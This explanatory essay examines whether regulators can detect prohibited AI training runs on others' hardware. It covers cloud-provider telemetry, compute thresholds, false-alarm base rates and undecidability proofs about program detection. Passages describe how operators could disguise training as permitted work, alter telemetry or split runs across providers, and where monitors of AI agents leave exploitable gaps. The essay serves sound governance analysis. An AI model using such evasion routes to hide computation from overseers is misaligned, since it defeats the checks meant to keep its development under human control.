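# Can regulators detect prohibited AI workloads on hardware they do not control?

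## What regulators want to detect and what they can see

Workload verification is the attempt to establish from outside what job a computer has been running. In AI governance, the verifier is a regulator, an inspector or a treaty body, and the computers are in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. The job, or workload, is usually either training, which produces an AI model, or inference, which uses a finished model. Many plans for restricting AI forbid some workloads and permit others. To enforce them, a verifier must tell forbidden workloads from permitted ones on machines that belong to someone else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both workload classification and workload verification among the field's unsolved technical problems.

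### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. To use one, a computer turns text into tokens (roughly, word fragments), represents them as numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the weights in each layer in turn. The last layer yields a prediction of the next token. This process is called a forward pass. Inference is a series of forward passes, and it doesn't change the weights.

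Training also begins with a forward pass. The program then compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next and computes the error, called the loss. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. These quantities are called gradients. The weight update then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on new text.

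The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get its output *y* = *Wx*. The forward pass needs only that one matrix multiplication. The backward pass starts with *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*, and computes two products of the same size: *gx*ᵀ, the gradient for the weights, and *W*ᵀ*g*, which it passes to the previous layer. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, so a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations per token for inference and 6*N* for training. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. For 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens, that is roughly 10²⁶, a number that recurs in AI law.

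Training and inference leave different physical traces. A training job holds intermediate results in memory until the backward pass needs them. When thousands of chips share the job, they have to pool their gradients for each update, which makes the traffic between them regular. An inference service exchanges data with its users all day, and its load rises and falls with their demand.

But training and inference overlap more than the definitions suggest. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.) The model typically generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the program then updates the weights according to how well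 the attempts went. Anyone drafting a ban on training that leaves inference legal has to decide how to treat a job that consists mostly of forward passes but also changes the model.

### Rules that depend on detection

The best-known compute threshold, a number of operations above which a training run falls under a rule, appeared in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two further duties. Owners of computing clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' existence and location. Cloud companies had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a model above the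 10²⁶ threshold.

The order also set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. To enforce that threshold, a verifier has to know what kind of data a model was trained on as well as how many operations the training used. Heim and colleagues complained that neither the order nor the EU's AI Act provided practical ways to spot-check or gather evidence, which left governments relying largely on what companies chose to report.

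American law still relies mainly on disclosure by developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight of frontier AI (the most capable models) built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

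The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, bears most directly on detection. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, set bounds on how fast capabilities grow "or on inputs to the development of frontier models". A bound on computing power, one such input, is of little use unless someone measures how much a company uses, and evaluators in a company's offices may not know about chips it runs elsewhere. A licensing rule has a milder version of this problem, because the regulator can examine developers who apply but needs another way to find those who don't.

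Verification would be most demanding under proposed international agreements. Several proposals would ban large training runs but allow existing models to stay in service. The chips would therefore keep running, and the verifier would have to establish that they were running permitted workloads, possibly in a country whose government wanted to hide how they were being used.

### Three tasks, and who controls the machines

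"Detecting prohibited workloads" covers three different tasks. The first is recognition, which means using some readings from chips whose location the verifier knows to decide whether a particular workload is training or something else that a rule forbids. The second is accounting for everything those chips did, so that no time or capacity remains in which an undeclared job could have run. This can be easier than recognition because the verifier checks the operator's own statement of its work against the evidence instead of identifying an unknown program from scratch. However, it requires complete records, while recognition can work with a sample. The third is finding chips the verifier does not know about, and analyzing known machines does not help with this.

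Finding unknown chips is a current concern. Hashim and colleagues report that at hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told Congress he had been unaware that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there. If the leading manufacturer's count of its own deliveries is in dispute, a verifier should not assume that a register of chips is complete.

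The difficulty of each task depends on who controls the hardware and software, and on which of them has something to hide. In the table, an "operator" owns or runs the hardware and controls its software, and a "tenant" is a customer who rents time on it. Telemetry is the data a chip or server reports about itself, such as power, temperature and memory use.

| Situation | Who controls the machine | Who may be hiding something | What the verifier can draw on |
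|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative cloud provider, suspect tenant | The provider runs the hardware; the tenant runs its own code on it | The tenant | The provider's billing, network and power records |
| Operator is the suspect | The operator, entirely | The operator | Declarations, telemetry the operator could alter, and any instruments the verifier is allowed to install |
| Hijacked machine | The owner on paper, partly an intruder in practice | The intruder | The owner's records, so far as the intruder has left them intact |
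| Unknown site | An operator the verifier has not identified | The operator | Traces outside the site, such as chip sales or electricity use |

Detection is easiest with a cooperative provider, because an honest party runs the hardware and the suspect cannot alter its billing records. When the operator is the suspect, the same telemetry passes through software that the suspect controls, so an accurate classifier may be classifying false readings. The owner of a hijacked machine usually wants the intruder caught but may not know that there is anything to look for. Results from one of these situations cannot be assumed to hold in another, so a high score on a cooperative provider's cloud is weak evidence that a classifier would work in a hostile state's data centre.

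### The cloud provider as witness

Heim and colleagues worked out the cooperative case in the most detail. They propose that companies renting out computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks do in the control of money laundering. Providers would secure their infrastructure, record how much computing power each customer used, verify certain facts about customers' workloads, and cut off access for customers who broke the rules.

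The plan rests on data that providers already hold. Names, addresses and payment details are the weakest evidence, because customers can falsify many of them. Heim and colleagues judge that it would be very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter billing data, which shows the chips the customer had and for how many hours. Providers also collect readings for a whole cluster, such as power consumption and traffic between machines, and some collect finer readings for each machine, such as how busy its chips and their memory are. A customer could change a workload to distort these technical readings, but this would probably reduce performance, by an amount the paper does not estimate. By design, providers generally do not look at customers' code or training data without permission, unless the law compels them or the health of the system requires it.

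A provider can use such data to try to determine what kind of workload a customer is running and how big it is. The simplest way to identify the kind of workload is to look only at what the customer ordered. In 2024, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network was far more likely than others to be planning a large training run. A finer test looks for the features that Heim and colleagues expected of frontier training at the time: fairly constant use of the chips, characteristic patterns of communication between them, and little traffic with the outside internet. Six commercial providers, interviewed between October 2023 and February 2024, indicated that they often collect this sort of data already to tune their services.

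Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider might turn this into a routine. The provider would first list the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be a short list. It would run or simulate known workloads on each and record the readings, then use those labelled examples to set thresholds or train a machine-learning classifier. Customers who wanted a listed configuration would then have to prove their identity and declare what they planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's output and have people investigate doubtful cases. Not relying on the classifier alone seems right, given how little such tools had been tested on real commercial clusters.

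The size of a workload is easier to estimate. To get an upper limit, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time the customer had them and the share of peak speed that such jobs usually reach. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the chip's usual rated speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the figure is nearer 40,000. Few customers have that many chips on either estimate. The executive order also had a gap, because 60,000 such chips reach only about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Their owner could have crossed the training threshold within three months using a cluster too small to report under the 10²⁰ rule.

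That multiplication gives the provider an estimate of how much computing the customer could have done. The customer could have used the same chips over the same months to serve users or to train twenty small models. Operation counters on the chips, memory traffic and power draw give better estimates, though power draw does not rise in proportion to work done. Even a perfect count is only an upper limit for any single job until someone establishes which operations belonged to it. A provider therefore needs both the classification and the count, and if a developer spreads a run over several providers, each can count only part of the total.

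Heim and colleagues call the classification of large training and inference workloads "likely feasible", and the evidence supports them when the tenant isn't trying to hide. They say the task gets harder when a tenant disguises a prohibited workload as a permitted one, and they expect the incentive to do this to grow as models become more lucrative. They consider it infeasible to determine finer details, such as which dataset a customer used, without seeing code or data, unless the hardware can produce a verifiable record of what it ran.

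Much of the most advanced AI work happens at companies that own their data centres, or at developers in close partnership with a large cloud provider. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply there too, and say that a company should not escape them by calling its use internal. That is sensible as law, but a developer that supplies its own computing power would be reporting on itself, and its billing records would lack the independence that made such records valuable as evidence.

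### Why a small error rate can be too large

A detector's detection rate is the share of prohibited workloads it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted workloads it flags. How far an inspector can trust an alarm depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all workloads that are prohibited.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 workloads are prohibited, a base rate of 0.2%. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 of the 9,980 permitted workloads. Only about one in 27 of the inspector's 518 alarms would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms and 19 real ones, which is a workable caseload. Overall accuracy, which papers on classifiers often report first, obscures this difference because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time.

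Heim and colleagues cited academic classifiers that reached about 95% accuracy, but warned that a 5% error rate might be prohibitive in practice because of the consequences when a provider wrongly reports a customer to the government. They propose filtering by size first. If only 100 customers rent enough chips to matter, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about five mistaken inquiries, which a regulator can settle by telephone. The compute threshold therefore identifies the runs that lawmakers care about and keeps the number of cases small enough for an imperfect detector to be useful.

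### Frontier models below the line

Both jobs get harder if dangerous models need less computing than lawmakers assumed. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A perfect detector of training runs above 10²⁶ operations would correctly not have flagged most of those releases.

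The statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more without contradicting it. Nesov, an outsider, guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could match it with a third as many, almost exactly the old threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models higher, at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

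backslashN drew a pessimistic conclusion about treaties. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model fits on a smaller cluster, more unwatched computing becomes dangerous, and sooner. Another commenter expected covert projects to be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov said that how much worse things get depends on where dangerous capabilities begin. Kaplan's figure does not show where that is, but it does mean that a fixed threshold needs regular revision.

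The obvious response is to lower the threshold. At 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff Sacks attacked, a 90-day run needs 4,000 to 6,000 H100s by the calculation above, and far more customers can rent that many. Sacks objected to the cost to smaller developers. A lower threshold also makes verification harder because it covers more permitted workloads. Unless violations rise proportionally, the base rate of violations falls and a larger share of alarms are false.

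Some in the industry would rather limit a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error of a model before reinforcement learning, and cross each limit only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One difficulty is that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It is also a number inside the developer's own program, so a verifier with only billing records and a power meter cannot read it.

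## What undecidability proves about detecting forbidden programs

Even a verifier who could read all of an operator's code, rather than just billing records and power meters, might not always be able to tell whether a job was forbidden. Mathematicians have proved that, for a large class of questions about programs, no program can answer correctly every time. Some writers on AI governance use these proofs to argue that nobody can fully enforce rules on what AI systems do. Whether the argument applies to rules about training runs depends on what the proofs assume.

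### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen brought the argument into computer security while working on a doctorate about computer viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) asked whether anyone could write a procedure, D, that takes the text of any program and reports whether it is a virus. D must always finish and never be wrong. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no procedure can meet that standard.

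Cohen assumes that D exists and describes a program, the contradictory virus, that D must misclassify. The program first runs D on its own code. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D reports that the program is harmless, it infects other files, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how D works, so it applies as much to an AI model that reads code as to a list of suspicious phrases.

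The proof had a small gap. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, a survey by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, reports that Franz Steinparz noticed in 1991 that D might itself be a virus. If so, the contradictory program would infect something by running D, and "virus" would be the right answer for it. Cohen had by then published a different proof that does not have this problem.

Cohen's practical conclusions were modest and have held up well. Defenders can build a detector for any particular virus, but some other virus can evade it. He suggested that defenders accept false alarms and misses in order to catch most viruses, and he foresaw that attackers who knew the alarm threshold would stay below it. In the journal version of the work, Cohen (1987) concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy.

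### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Cohen's second proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives an accessible account of both proofs. Running the program is not enough to answer the question, because a program that is still going after a million steps may stop at the next one. Turing's proof uses the same kind of contradiction as the contradictory virus. If a procedure could always tell whether a program stops, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

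Evans then shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. The proof adds a file-infecting routine to the end of any program P. The combined program reaches that routine only if P stops, so a detector that could determine whether the combined program is a virus could also determine whether P stops.

One complication is that P might infect files itself and also run forever, in which case the detector would correctly report a virus although P never stops. Evans avoids this by redirecting everything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system. P stops or runs forever exactly as before, but only the attached routine can infect a real file. (His printed formula has a stray "not" in front of the detector, which reverses the answer, but his explanation in words is right.) Since no procedure solves the halting problem, no perfect virus detector exists.

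The argument does not depend on anything specific to infection, and H. G. Rice proved the general version in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on the output a program gives for each possible input. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let *q* be a program that has it. For any machine *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program that runs *M* on *w*, ignores the result, and then runs *q* on its own input. If *M* stops on *w*, the new program computes the same function as *q* and so has the property. If *M* runs forever, the new program outputs nothing and so lacks it. Anyone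 who could decide the property could therefore decide whether *M* stops on *w*. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.

The theorem's conditions matter for AI rules. It covers only properties of the function a program computes, which excludes "this program fills more than a page" and "this program finishes within an hour". It rules out a detector that handles every program in a Turing-complete language, always answers and is never wrong. A Turing-complete language is one that can express any computation, as nearly all ordinary programming languages can. Evans points out that anyone can build a detector that avoids one kind of error, since flagging nothing gives no false alarms and flagging everything gives no misses.

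### Catching a violation and certifying compliance

Proving a program forbidden may be harder or easier than proving it allowed. This difference matters to an inspector, but a yes-or-no question hides it. Pérez-Acle (2026) separates the two tasks in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

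Pérez-Acle considers a rule that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he pictures as opening a safe. A regulator can confirm a violation by running the program until the safe opens, and the number of steps it took is the evidence. In general, no such evidence exists for compliance. One of his examples is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and the safe stayed shut, but this doesn't prove that it would stay shut in later steps.

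The general proof replaces the search for a counterexample to Goldbach with an arbitrary machine *M*. A program that runs *M* and then opens the safe is compliant exactly when *M* never stops. If every compliant program came with checkable evidence of its compliance, anyone could solve the halting problem by running *M* while searching for the evidence, because eventually either *M* would stop or the evidence would turn up. The halting problem is unsolvable, so for a prohibition, no system of evidence can clear every compliant program, although watching can confirm every violation.

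For two other rules, evidence can confirm neither all the violations nor all the compliant cases: that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and that the program must eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle attributes all these limits to the fact that evidence can confirm a category of behaviour only when a finite record of visible events settles it and no later event can undo it. A longer rulebook does not remove these limits, because any correct rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some compliant program only about *n* bits long.

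These results qualify Cohen's claim that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable too. He was right that clearing programs is undecidable, but detecting forbidden behaviour as it happens is easier, and a mechanism that can also intervene is more powerful still. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that analysis that must finish before a program runs can enforce only decidable policies, while a monitor that watches the running program can enforce more. For example, no analysis can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will ever write to the part of a disk that starts the computer, but a monitor can enforce a ban on such writes by stepping in just before one happens.

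No monitor can enforce "this program must eventually finish", because a program that is still running might finish later. Rewriting programs before they run makes additional policies enforceable. Hamlen and colleagues describe an administrator who wants to hide a file's existence from untrusted programs. The administrator can alter every program so that its directory listings omit the file, without determining which programs would have reacted to the file.

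A verifier who can interrupt jobs on a cooperative provider's cloud has the powers of a monitor, unlike one who only receives code for review. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can prove that the program did it. A duty to register training runs only partly fits this advice, because the record can prove that an operator registered a run but not that there were no unregistered runs.

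### What a time limit buys

Pérez-Acle next considers rules that cover only the first *T* steps of a program. Whether a program breaks such a rule is always decidable, because anyone can run it for *T* steps and check. The remaining question is whether a checker could save time by reading the code instead.

It cannot do so for every program. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that answers early leaves the program enough time to make the answer false. If *t* is the checker's running time on this program, then on ordinary assumptions about how efficiently one program can simulate another,

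*c*(*t* + *ℓ*) ≥ *T* − *c*₀

where *c* and *c*₀ are constants for the given checker. The term *ℓ* is the length of the checker's input, which grows only with the logarithm of *T* and soon becomes negligible. An always-correct checker therefore needs time roughly proportional to *T* on at least some programs. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers at eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program written to contradict it. The one that simulated the whole budget was right every time. The other seven, which included one that simulated half the budget and one that flipped a coin, were wrong every time.

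This result also weakens the common reply that undecidability doesn't apply to real computers because they are finite. In principle, simulating a deterministic machine with limited memory for long enough settles whether it stops. As Evans explains, such a machine has a limited number of states, and if it returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. But even a very cheap computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (Evans gives 81 digits, which is far too few.) Pérez-Acle proves that any always-correct checker for programs that use *m* bits of memory takes on the order of 2^*m* steps in the worst case, and that it needs more memory than the programs it judges, give or take a constant.

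A limit on computing time helps much more than a limit on memory. Under the budget theorem, a perfect advance check of a job of 10²⁶ operations would take something like 10²⁶ operations in the worst case, about as many as the job itself. No regulator would run that much computation for every job it reviewed, but a large developer's machines can.

### Looking for one known program

Antivirus companies mostly search for viruses they have already seen. A verifier might likewise have a copy of a banned program and want to find where else it is running. Cohen's proof does not rule this out, because it shows only that every detector misclassifies some program, and that program may differ between detectors.

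In 2000 David Chess and Steve White described a virus that no algorithm can detect without error, as 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains. The virus changes part of its own code as it spreads, so it is a family of programs. For any proposed detector, that family includes a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector clears it. The detector therefore either misses a virus or raises a false alarm, since a program that does not spread is not a virus. Selçuk and colleagues add that the result still holds if the detector may answer either way about programs infected with other viruses. Even a complete understanding of a virus sample does not guarantee that an error-free detector exists.

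Viruses in practice have limited length and run on known systems, and these limits make detecting them decidable. *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (Spinellis, 2003) examines how hard detection then is by comparing it with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. Reliably identifying these viruses is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Whether such a method exists is the open P versus NP question.

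Spinellis's construction is a virus that carries a counter, a flag and a formula with *N* variables. Each new generation reads the counter as a list of true-or-false values, tests the formula on them, sets the flag if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter. In his small example, the formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀", four generations try all four combinations and the third sets the flag. The original virus can give rise to a version with the counter at 2^*N* and the flag set exactly when the formula has a solution. A detector that was fast and always right about whether such a version can arise would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, and P would equal NP.

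Until this autumn, many computer scientists would have gone further and said that the worst cases take exponential time. That belief rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes at least 2^(*cn*) time for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as exp(*n*/√log *n*), slightly more slowly than the hypothesis allowed.

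Spinellis's theorem does not depend on the hypothesis, because he only translates one problem into the other, which works however hard satisfiability is. But we can no longer infer from his theorem that the problem takes strictly exponential time in the worst case. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still find a weaker claim plausible, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero. If they are right, P does not equal NP, and the worst cases of Spinellis's problem remain infeasible to solve for large inputs.

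The refutation changes nothing yet for anyone writing a detector. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer's memory could hold. Anthropic's algorithm is no more usable, since *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of its type offers any gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

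Spinellis thought virus scanners could still work despite his result. A detector could flag every program with the general structure of his virus, whether or not its formula had a solution. This check would take time proportional to the length of the program. It would raise a few false alarms, but he expected users to tolerate them because harmless programs with that structure are rare.

### The case for applying Rice's theorem to AI

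McCann makes the fullest case that these limits constrain AI governance in *The Two Boundaries* (2026). McCann, who works at the company Mashin, writes about AI agents that send emails, change databases and call other software. These agents write and run code in Turing-complete languages such as Python. Any useful policy permits some programs and forbids others, and whether a program complies depends on what it does.

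Rice's theorem is about programs' outputs. McCann applies it to their actions by treating each program as a function that takes an input and returns both an output and a trace, which lists every effect the program had. Whether the trace complies with the policy is then a property of that function, and no algorithm can decide it for every program. Lack of effort is therefore not the only reason content filters and code reviewers make errors. A better algorithm can make fewer errors, but any algorithm that always gives an answer will be wrong about some programs.

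McCann adds that even a small gap in monitoring becomes more likely to be hit as an agent takes more actions. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 actions falls in the gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For 1,000 actions it is 99.996%. He accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses, but not where a single failure would be very harmful.

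Others have drawn the same conclusion. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) uses the example of an agent that must stay within a refund limit, and says that the gap between what governance systems promise and what they can prove follows from mathematics. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students to test vendors' claims against Rice's theorem, including claims to have verified that an AI system is aligned. That seems a good habit, because no company can keep a promise to detect every violation in arbitrary code without false alarms.

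The argument could be applied to data centres. An operator can submit any program, and a ban on training is a rule about what programs do, so every workload classifier would have to fail on some programs. An operator with something to hide would have a strong reason to find them. McCann does not make this argument, because he writes about agents' effects rather than their use of computing power.

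His remedy does not carry over either. He would let programs compute freely but act only through structured requests, which a single checkpoint would approve or refuse. A computer can always determine whether a request carries the right permission, because this only requires checking a piece of data. But training a model is computing, so unless access to the chips also requires permission, an agent could train whatever it liked and would meet the checkpoint only when it tried to use or export the result.

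### Whether "this is training" is a property of the right kind

Pérez-Acle gives three questions for deciding whether his theorems apply to a real system: whether the programs can express any computation with no fixed bound on running time, whether the rule concerns visible behaviour, and whether a machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict. For a rule on training runs, the answer to the first question is no, because a cluster has a known number of chips and a review covers a known number of days. Only the budget theorem then applies, and it implies that perfect advance checks are possible but require a lot of computation. The answer to the third question is also no in most legal systems, because inspectors act on purchase records and witnesses, which do not provide mathematical proof.

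Regulators also tolerate some error, and most programs are not hard to classify. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% would commit the violation, opening the safe, and measured how many of these violators a short trial run would miss. Among the longest programs, an 8-step trial missed 30.2% of violators and a 32-step trial missed 0.2%. Trials of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. He concludes that the obstacle to detection comes from adversaries and seldom arises by chance.

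That comfort is limited because verifiers worry mainly about adversaries. Still, the proofs show less about adversaries than they appear to. They guarantee that every detector is wrong about some program, but they give no error rate, and the programs they construct do nothing except make the detector wrong. Somebody hiding a training run needs a program that trains a useful model at an affordable cost and avoids detection. No theorem in this line of work shows whether such programs exist for every detector, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

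Rice's theorem does not apply to a compute threshold. Whether a machine performed more than *N* operations depends on the resources it used, and two programs that compute the same function can use very different amounts. Hamlen and colleagues give a close parallel in "terminates within 100 steps", which is decidable because an analyst can simulate the program for 100 steps on every input it could have read by then. For past activity, a regulator does not even need simulation. Once a quarter is over, the record of what a cluster did in it is finite, and a complete record would settle compliance as firmly as violation. Compliance is harder to establish than violation when the rule is that a program must "never" do something, but a reporting period removes that asymmetry by setting an end date.

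Training is harder to classify under Rice's theorem, which covers properties of the function a program computes. Most rules and engineers use "training" to mean a way of arriving at a result, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. For example, two programs could take no input and print the weights of the same finished model. One computes the weights from stored training data through repeated forward passes, backward passes and updates, while the other stores the weights and copies them out. Both compute the same function, but only the first trains a model.

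Training is still hard to predict from code. Evans's reduction applies if the constructed program runs an arbitrary program P, with any training removed from P, and then trains a model. The combined program trains a model exactly when P stops, so no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever train one. McCann's method of adding a trace to the output gives the same result. Whether this result applies to a rule depends on whether the rule covers what code might do or what a machine did.

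| Question | What it concerns | What the theorems imply |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code compute the same function as a known training program? | The function computed | Undecidable, by Rice's theorem |
| Will this code ever train a model? | Events in a future with no time limit | Undecidable, by reduction from the halting problem |
| Will this job finish within *N* operations on this input? | Resources, in advance | Decidable, but no always-correct check is much faster than running the job in the worst case |
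| Did this cluster perform more than *N* operations last quarter? | Resources, in the past | No obstacle; it is a matter of measurement |
| Did this cluster train a model last quarter? | Events in the past | No obstacle if the records are complete and the rule defines training |

Most of the rules proposed so far involve the last two questions. But a rule about training has to define the term, so a legislature still has to decide how to treat reinforcement learning. Undecidability does not make that decision harder.

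### Approving a list of programs

Where a verifier does have to judge code in advance, it can avoid the impossible task by asking for less. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper rarely has to admit every harmless program. Let *O* be the set of programs it is obliged to admit, *P* the set it is permitted to admit, and *A* the set it does admit. It needs only

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

so that everything it must admit gets in and nothing forbidden does. He proves that a gatekeeper which always reaches a verdict can meet this standard exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between the other two. If *O* equals *P*, the gatekeeper has to admit every harmless program and the original impossibility returns. If *O* is a short list of recognisable programs, the task can be trivial.

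The Linux operating system already works this way for eBPF programs, which extend its core. A verifier admits programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm. How many harmless programs are rejected depends heavily on what people want to run. Pérez-Acle exhaustively checked 483,641 very short programs, and methods that were never wrong classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe. In a separate test on small abstract machines, he used the crudest possible list, which admitted only machines containing no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the permitted machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

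A data centre that serves finished models may need only a small set of programs, so a list of approved software looks more practical there than in a research laboratory that writes new training code every day. The verifier also needs to know that the approved program is the one running, which signed statements from the hardware are meant to confirm.

All these theorems assume favorable conditions for the checker. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper is given the rule, may read the code and has unlimited time, so it fails only because of the limits of computation. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from a simpler one, in which the mechanism cannot observe the relevant events and no amount of computing power would help. A verifier facing a hostile operator usually has this simpler problem, since the operator might not hand over a log or readable code. Even a complete log of the arithmetic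 would need interpreting, because a backward pass consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as a forward pass.

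## Obfuscation and homomorphic encryption: what they hide and what they cost

Undecidability limits what a checker can learn even from readable code, and cryptography can make the code or the data unreadable. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand, and homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it. For a verifier, the computational overhead of these methods matters as much as the proofs behind them, because hardly anyone could afford to hide a large training run if doing so made it thousands of times more expensive.

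### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

Programmers have scrambled code for decades, for instance by giving variables meaningless names, and malware authors rely on such tricks. But there is no guarantee that the tricks will stop a patient reader. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* whether a guarantee was possible. Their ideal was a "virtual black box", meaning that a reader could efficiently work out nothing from the obfuscated code that they could not also work out by running the program and looking at its outputs. If an obfuscator could do this for all programs, it would provide a practical counterpart to Rice's theorem, and reviewing obfuscated code would be no better than testing it.

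"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" (Barak et al., 2001) proves that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it. The core of the proof uses two programs that share two long random secrets, *a* and *b*. Program *C* outputs *b* when its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as input, runs it on *a*, and reports whether the result is *b*. Someone who can only query the two programs has almost no chance of guessing *a*, so *C* looks just like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who holds the code of *C*, however scrambled, can feed it to *D* and get a match, which shows that *C* does not always output 0. The result holds even for obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately.

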